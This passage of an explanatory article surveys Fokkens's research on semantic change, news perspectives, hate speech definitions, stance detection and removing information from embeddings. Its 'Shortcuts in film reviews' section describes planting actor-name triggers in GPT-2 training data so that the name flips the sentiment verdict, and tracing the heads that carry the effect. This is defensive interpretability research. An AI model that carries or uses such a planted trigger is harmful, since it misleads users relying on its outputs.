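- Compare several kinds of model, and several random starts of the same model.
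- Look at a wider circle of neighbouring words when their ranks are unstable.
- Include control words that ought not to show the same change.

Neither of them was an expert on race, and they acknowledged that specialists might have chosen words that gave steadier results. Better words would still not remove the effect of the random start. Agreement between models does not prove that a change is real either, since they all learn from the same texts and may share their biases. According to *Challenges for Computational Lexical Semantic Change* (2021), researchers working on historical texts can be sure that an expected change is present only if people annotate the texts by hand, which is expensive and yields a small test set.

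The choice of method still matters with newer models. Hoeken, Alacam and colleagues (2023), a team that included Fokkens and Sommerauer, looked for differences in how political communities use the same loaded terms in Dutch and English. They could detect these differences with older embeddings, which represent each word as one list of numbers, and with a new method that used a language model to predict which words could replace a term. Measuring distances between newer embeddings, which vary with the sentence, gave no clear signal, even when the researchers artificially created extreme shifts.

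### Who says what, and with what attitude

Provenance shows which text a claim came from, but media researchers also want to know whose claim it is and how that source presents it. Fokkens, Vossen and colleagues (2017) proposed *GRaSP* (Grounded Representation and Source Perspective), a scheme for recording both parts of a perspective, the content and the attitude.

GRaSP separates an event from the passages that mention it, as BiographyNet had done. Suppose one newspaper reports that a factory closure will eliminate 200 jobs, and another quotes a minister who doubts the figure. A simple database of facts would have to accept the number or leave it out. With GRaSP, a researcher can store the closure once and link both passages to it, recording who makes each claim, how certain they are and how they feel about it. Fokkens and colleagues wanted researchers to use such records to judge the reliability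 of information, follow changes in viewpoint and compare the beliefs of political groups. Vossen, Baez and colleagues (2018) also used GRaSP in a humanoid robot that had to deal with uncertain and conflicting information.

The scheme's records are only as accurate as the programs that fill them in. If a program attributes the minister's doubts to the newspaper, the record will look precise but be wrong, so the link back to the passage is as important here as in BiographyNet.

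In a 2018 study, Fokkens, Wouter van Atteveldt and others used microportraits to examine how Dutch news described Muslims. A microportrait is the impression a single text gives of a person or group through the words it applies to them. A word count across many articles might show that "Muslim" and "violent" often occur together, but not whether the articles call Muslims violent or report violence against them. A microportrait links each description to the person or group it describes. The study was a first trial of the method, and its results were preliminary.

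A collection of microportraits still leaves out much of the context. A newspaper may repeat a stereotype to criticise it, or describe someone differently as the facts of a story emerge. Remijnse, Sommerauer and colleagues (2024), again with Fokkens and Vossen, addressed the second problem in *Tracking Perspectives on Event Participants*. They used Dutch news about the Utrecht shooting and the downing of flight MH17, in which annotators had linked each mention of a participant to the real person or thing. They also knew how long after the event each article appeared, so they could track how often articles mentioned each participant, and in what role, over time. This method preserves far more context than automatic extraction, but it relies on careful manual work, and the study covered only two events.

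Media researchers still need programs that recognise viewpoints in larger collections. Reuver, Verberne and Fokkens (2024) tested such programs much as the racism study had recommended, registering their hypotheses in advance and using seven datasets. Extra training on whether one sentence follows from another improved the results considerably, but not on every dataset. Training on more topics made no difference. Media researchers should therefore retest a program that works well on one debate before using it on another.

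## Bias, hate speech and the inner workings of language models

Media researchers who want to find viewpoints automatically first have to decide what counts as a viewpoint. Developers of hate speech filters likewise have to decide what counts as hate speech, but with more at stake, since a filter that is too broad can silence legitimate speech and one that is too narrow can leave people exposed to abuse. In her recent work, Fokkens has asked developers to state what a system should detect and why, and then to test whether and how the model does that.

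### Defining hate speech

Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, argue that the right definition depends on the job. A social media platform may want a broad definition, while a tool for law enforcement should find only punishable speech. The team, which included Fokkens and a specialist in criminal law, proposed five criteria for writing a definition:

1. **Target groups.** Belgian law covers groups defined by language, for example, but Dutch law does not.
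2. **Dominance.** Developers can include attacks on socially dominant groups, leave them out, or include only serious cases such as calls for violence.
3. **The speaker.** A definition may exempt people who reclaim a slur against their own group. It may also treat a chief executive's remark about female engineers as worse than a stranger's.
4. **The reference to the group.** The text must contain a slur, a stereotype or a group characteristic, which can simply be the group's name. "They should lock you up!" is a threat, but without such a reference it is not hate speech.
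5. **Possible consequences.** Most definitions cover incitement to violence or hatred. Some add discrimination or insults to a group.

One of the paper's mild examples is "Women really have a horrible sense of fashion with their white sneakers!" The table applies two invented definitions to it.

| Criterion | Platform that wants a friendly atmosphere | Tool for finding incitement |
|---|---|---|
| Target groups | Include women | Include women |
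| Dominant groups | Left out | Included |
| Speaker | Ignored | Ignored |
| Reference | Group's name is enough | Group's name is enough |
| Consequences | Violence, hatred, discrimination or insult | Violence or hatred |
| Label | Hate speech | Not hate speech |

Published definitions differ in a similar way. One definition collected in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) covers "ascribing negative attributes or deficiencies" to people because they belong to a group, which would include the remark about sneakers. Another covers only "abusive speech", which probably would not include it.

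Khurana and colleagues compared 20 English datasets and found that none of the definitions mentioned the speaker and few mentioned dominance. Someone choosing a dataset therefore often cannot tell what its labels mean. Other researchers have since used the criteria. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applies them to hate based on sexual orientation.

The criteria do not settle hard cases. Dutch law protects the members of a religion but leaves ample room to criticize the religion itself, and the team admitted that the two can be hard to separate. People who label the data also bring their own biases, however clear the instructions. But a written definition at least lets outsiders see what a developer has chosen to leave out.

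### Checking whether a model follows its definition

A model can still ignore a good definition. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DefVerify*, proposed a check in three steps:

1. Use the criteria to list what a dataset's definition includes, excludes and leaves open.
2. Train a model on the dataset and test it on simple sentences that represent each aspect. The team extended HateCheck, an existing set of 2,968 test sentences, and expected at least about 80% accuracy on whatever the definition covered.
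3. Where the model fails, search the training data for a likely cause.

They applied this to six widely used datasets with two fairly small language models, fBERT and RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Main gap between definition and model |
|---|---|
| Davidson | Good on incitement to violence, only average on incitement to hatred and group insults |
| Founta | Average on incitement to hatred and group insults, with many false alarms |
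| Measuring Hate Speech Corpus | Missed much of the hate against groups it was meant to cover, including men |
| HateXplain | Missed hate speech of most kinds |
| Talat and Hovy | Poor on racism and sexism, the two things it was meant to cover |
| Dynamically Generated Hate Speech | Good on most aspects, but flagged attacks on white people, which its definition excluded |

The third step turned up some plausible causes. In the Talat and Hovy training data, only 64 texts contained the word "black", and annotators had marked just 11 of those as racist. In the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, annotators had labelled one text that called men trash as hate and two similar ones as harmless.

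The test sentences are deliberately easy, so a failure is more informative than a success. The best dataset shares authors with HateCheck, but their content barely overlaps, and models trained on this dataset also did best on the other datasets' test sets. A larger limitation is that the team did not test models that generate text. Developers can now give such a model a definition in a prompt. They could still carry out the first two steps, but the third requires training data they usually can't access.

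HateCheck also rests on the assumption that each sentence has one right label once the definition is fixed. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a position paper co-written by Fokkens, distinguishes two reasons why people may disagree. An ambiguous text lacks information. For example, a slur may be hateful or reclaimed, depending on who wrote it. A polyphonic text is clear, but people can reasonably judge it differently. Everyone understands "I hate boomers", but not everyone thinks boomers can be targets of hate speech. A model should look for the missing context in the first case and give the range of opinion in the second.

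The paper sets seven requirements. A model should recognise that a text calls for subjective judgement, which kind of subjectivity is involved and what causes it. It should then predict people's judgements, reflect how common each one is, represent minority views and present the result in a way users can cope with. If 60 of 100 readers find a comment offensive, a model trained on the majority label learns only "offensive" and nothing about the 40 readers who judged it differently.

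Khurana and colleagues examined 64 papers and found that most focused on predicting judgements. None directly tested whether a model could tell ambiguity from polyphony, and none studied how to present disagreement to users. The survey was not exhaustive, and a single author classified each paper. The team also offers no ready measure of polyphony and acknowledges that a full list of opinions may overwhelm the user.

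### Viewpoints for a news recommender

In *Investigating the Robustness of Modelling Decisions for Few-Shot Cross-Topic Stance Detection*, part of the news recommender project, Reuver, Verberne and Fokkens (2024) argue that a healthy democracy needs people to encounter different viewpoints. They describe their aim of promoting diversity and "democratic, deliberative debate" as normative. They also warn that a government could use the same technology to find and censor dissent, and they condemn such uses.

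To serve this goal, a recommender has to recognise viewpoints even on topics that were not in its training data. In *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?*, Reuver, Verberne and colleagues (2021) repeated a seemingly encouraging experiment by Nils Reimers and colleagues, who had trained BERT, an early language model, on arguments about seven controversial topics and tested it on an eighth. The new average F-score was 61.7, almost the same as the original 61.3, but scores ranged widely by topic, from 53.0 on gun control to 69.3 on cloning. A larger version of BERT failed on one topic in five of ten runs because it labelled every sentence "no argument".

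Some errors came from missing background knowledge. People argue that innocents will die when they support gun control, but also when they oppose abortion or the death penalty. BERT classified "Mentally ill patients may be put to death" as support for the death penalty. A recommender that made this mistake could present two articles from the same side to a reader as a balanced pair.

As a possible remedy, the 2024 study tested asking a model only whether two texts take the same side, which in theory requires less knowledge of the topic. This change alone made no real difference. On datasets with two labels and unfamiliar topics, the average score was 54.3, against 55.2 for the usual pro-or-con task. The change helped more when the model read both texts together and had extra training on whether one sentence follows from another. This training raised the average from 53.9 to 62.3.

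According to the abstract, reading the texts together is generally better, but the results section shows a slight overall advantage for reading them separately, so it is unclear which works better. Reuver and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes their mixed results easier to trust, although they postponed some of the planned tests.

### Mean Projection: removing one kind of information

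Even when a model gives the right answers, it may rely on information it should not use. In the simplest form of probing, researchers train a small classifier to read a property, such as gender, from a model's embeddings. If the classifier succeeds, the embeddings contain the information, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by removing the information and seeing what changes. Developers also remove information to prevent discrimination, for instance in a program that screens job applications.

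In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed a simple method called Mean Projection. Suppose group A has embeddings at (3,1) and (1,3), and group B at (-1,2) and (1,2).

1. Average each group. A's average is (2,2) and B's is (0,2).
2. Subtract one average from the other. The difference is (2,0), which points along the first coordinate.
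3. Remove that direction from every embedding. If *w* is the direction scaled to length 1, each embedding *p* becomes *p* − (*p*·*w*)*w*. Here *w* is (1,0), so the first coordinate becomes 0.

A's points are now at (0,1) and (0,3), and both of B's are at (0,2). Both groups average (0,2). Before the change, the line *x* + *y* = 3.5 separated the groups perfectly. Now no straight line can, because B's points lie between A's. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and the direction to remove is usually a mixture of many of them.

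*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) had introduced the popular alternative, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier, which separates groups with a straight boundary, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats the process on what is left. In the version that Haghighatkhah and colleagues analysed, the direction depends mainly on points near the boundary, so one round can leave much of the difference between the groups in place. Each further round may damage unrelated information.

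The team compared the methods on English word embeddings, using 7,500 words with male associations, 7,500 with female associations and 7,500 with neutral ones. They also tested a program that predicts people's occupations from their biographies.

| Test | Mean Projection | INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier's accuracy on three groups (chance is 33.3%) | About 34% | 34.9% after 12 rounds |
| Nearest neighbours that changed, out of 120 | 8 | 43 |
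| Small neural network's accuracy on two groups (chance is 50%) | 81.6% | 85.0% |
| Gender bias of professions, judged by neighbouring words (85.2% before) | 74.5% | 73.4% |
| Reduction in the gender gap when predicting occupations with BERT | 52.2% | 64.3% |

Mean Projection disturbed the embeddings much less, but with BERT, INLP closed more of the gender gap. INLP also raised the embeddings' agreement with human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. The team got an average of 0.478 by applying Mean Projection and then removing random directions, so the improvement had little to do with gender and came from reducing the number of dimensions.

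The main limitation of both methods is that they remove only the information a linear classifier can use. In the small example, a program that measures distance from (0,2) can still separate A from B every time. In the real embeddings, a small neural network still classified gender correctly in 81.6% of cases. Changing the embeddings also doesn't guarantee fair behaviour, since about half of the gender gap in predicting occupations remained with BERT.

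Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2019 that methods of this kind cover up gender bias in embeddings without removing it. The table includes their neighbour test, and the modest improvement on it suggests that their objection still holds. Haghighatkhah and colleagues do not claim to remove bias completely and advise developers to test the finished system on realistic data.

They also acknowledged that a few extreme points can distort an average. Their second method uses a kind of median instead and has a mathematical guarantee, but it takes too long to compute for real embeddings. Nora Belrose and colleagues later developed LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property but needs more computation than Mean Projection.

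### Does the model use what it contains?

Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, removes information from a model to test whether the model relies on it. If BERT predicts words less well without grammatical information, it was probably using that information. This conclusion holds only if the removal did no other damage.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) therefore compared each removal with removing the same number of random directions as a control. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before any change. The table shows its accuracy afterwards, with the control in brackets.

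| Information removed | INLP | Mean Projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations between words | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed word classes | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Broad word classes | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

INLP used 779 projections to remove grammatical relations from embeddings with only 768 coordinates. With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal in two of three cases, so the drop in performance cannot be attributed to the loss of grammatical information. Mean Projection used only 41 projections. Random removal on that scale hardly affected BERT, while targeted removal lowered its performance by almost 15 percentage points.

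Even with this control, part of the drop may reflect the size of the change to the embeddings. In a related test in which BERT had to predict hidden words, removing the targeted directions changed the embeddings much more than removing the same number of random ones. A second control partly addresses this problem. When the team gave the correct grammatical labels back, accuracy rose to 96.8% after Mean Projection but only to 87.1% after INLP, so most of what Mean Projection had removed was probably the intended information.

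The results come from one model, three properties and one reported run, although the team saw similar results in other runs. INLP is still common. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cited it without mentioning either alternative.

### Shortcuts in film reviews

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a pattern that happens to go with the right answer in its training data. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one in the data they used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They altered 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, inserting one actor's name into positive reviews or another's into negative ones.

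When a test review contained the name associated with the opposite verdict, the model's accuracy fell by 33 percentage points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model got every such test review wrong.

To trace how the actor's name affected the verdict, the team replaced it with a neutral one and swapped the activity of individual model components between the two versions. Early layers retrieved information linked to the name. A few attention heads (components that move information between word positions) in late layers then pushed the model towards a verdict. In effect, the name triggered a verdict before the model had processed the whole review. These components accounted for 57% of the effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones.

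Switching off the heads reduced the average loss from 30 points to 6 and hardly affected reviews with their original names. This is strong evidence that Eshuijs and colleagues had found most of the mechanism, but they studied only one kind of shortcut in one small model. They also note that later heads can sometimes compensate for disabled ones.

They also built a tool that traces the heads' early predictions back to particular words. It separated planted names from neutral ones better than two established methods for highlighting important words. Such methods often disagree. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) found that they systematically select different classes of words, but agree more when researchers compare whole phrases.

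### Public statements on AI

Besides giving an inaugural lecture on language models, Fokkens has described her research interests in a statement on the VU Amsterdam website. In it, she asks whether the media describe events differently when the people involved have a certain ethnic background. She says her tools for such questions produce patterns that historians and social scientists can read directly. She does not discuss AI risk, regulation or the claims of AI companies there.

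Her joint papers contain more direct statements about using AI. In the shortcut paper, she and her co-authors call research into the computations inside language models "crucial for safe deployment". In *DefVerify*, Khurana and colleagues did not test large models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, because the models' training data is often unknown. They also considered this way of learning too poorly understood to rely on for hate speech detection, which they regard as safety-critical.
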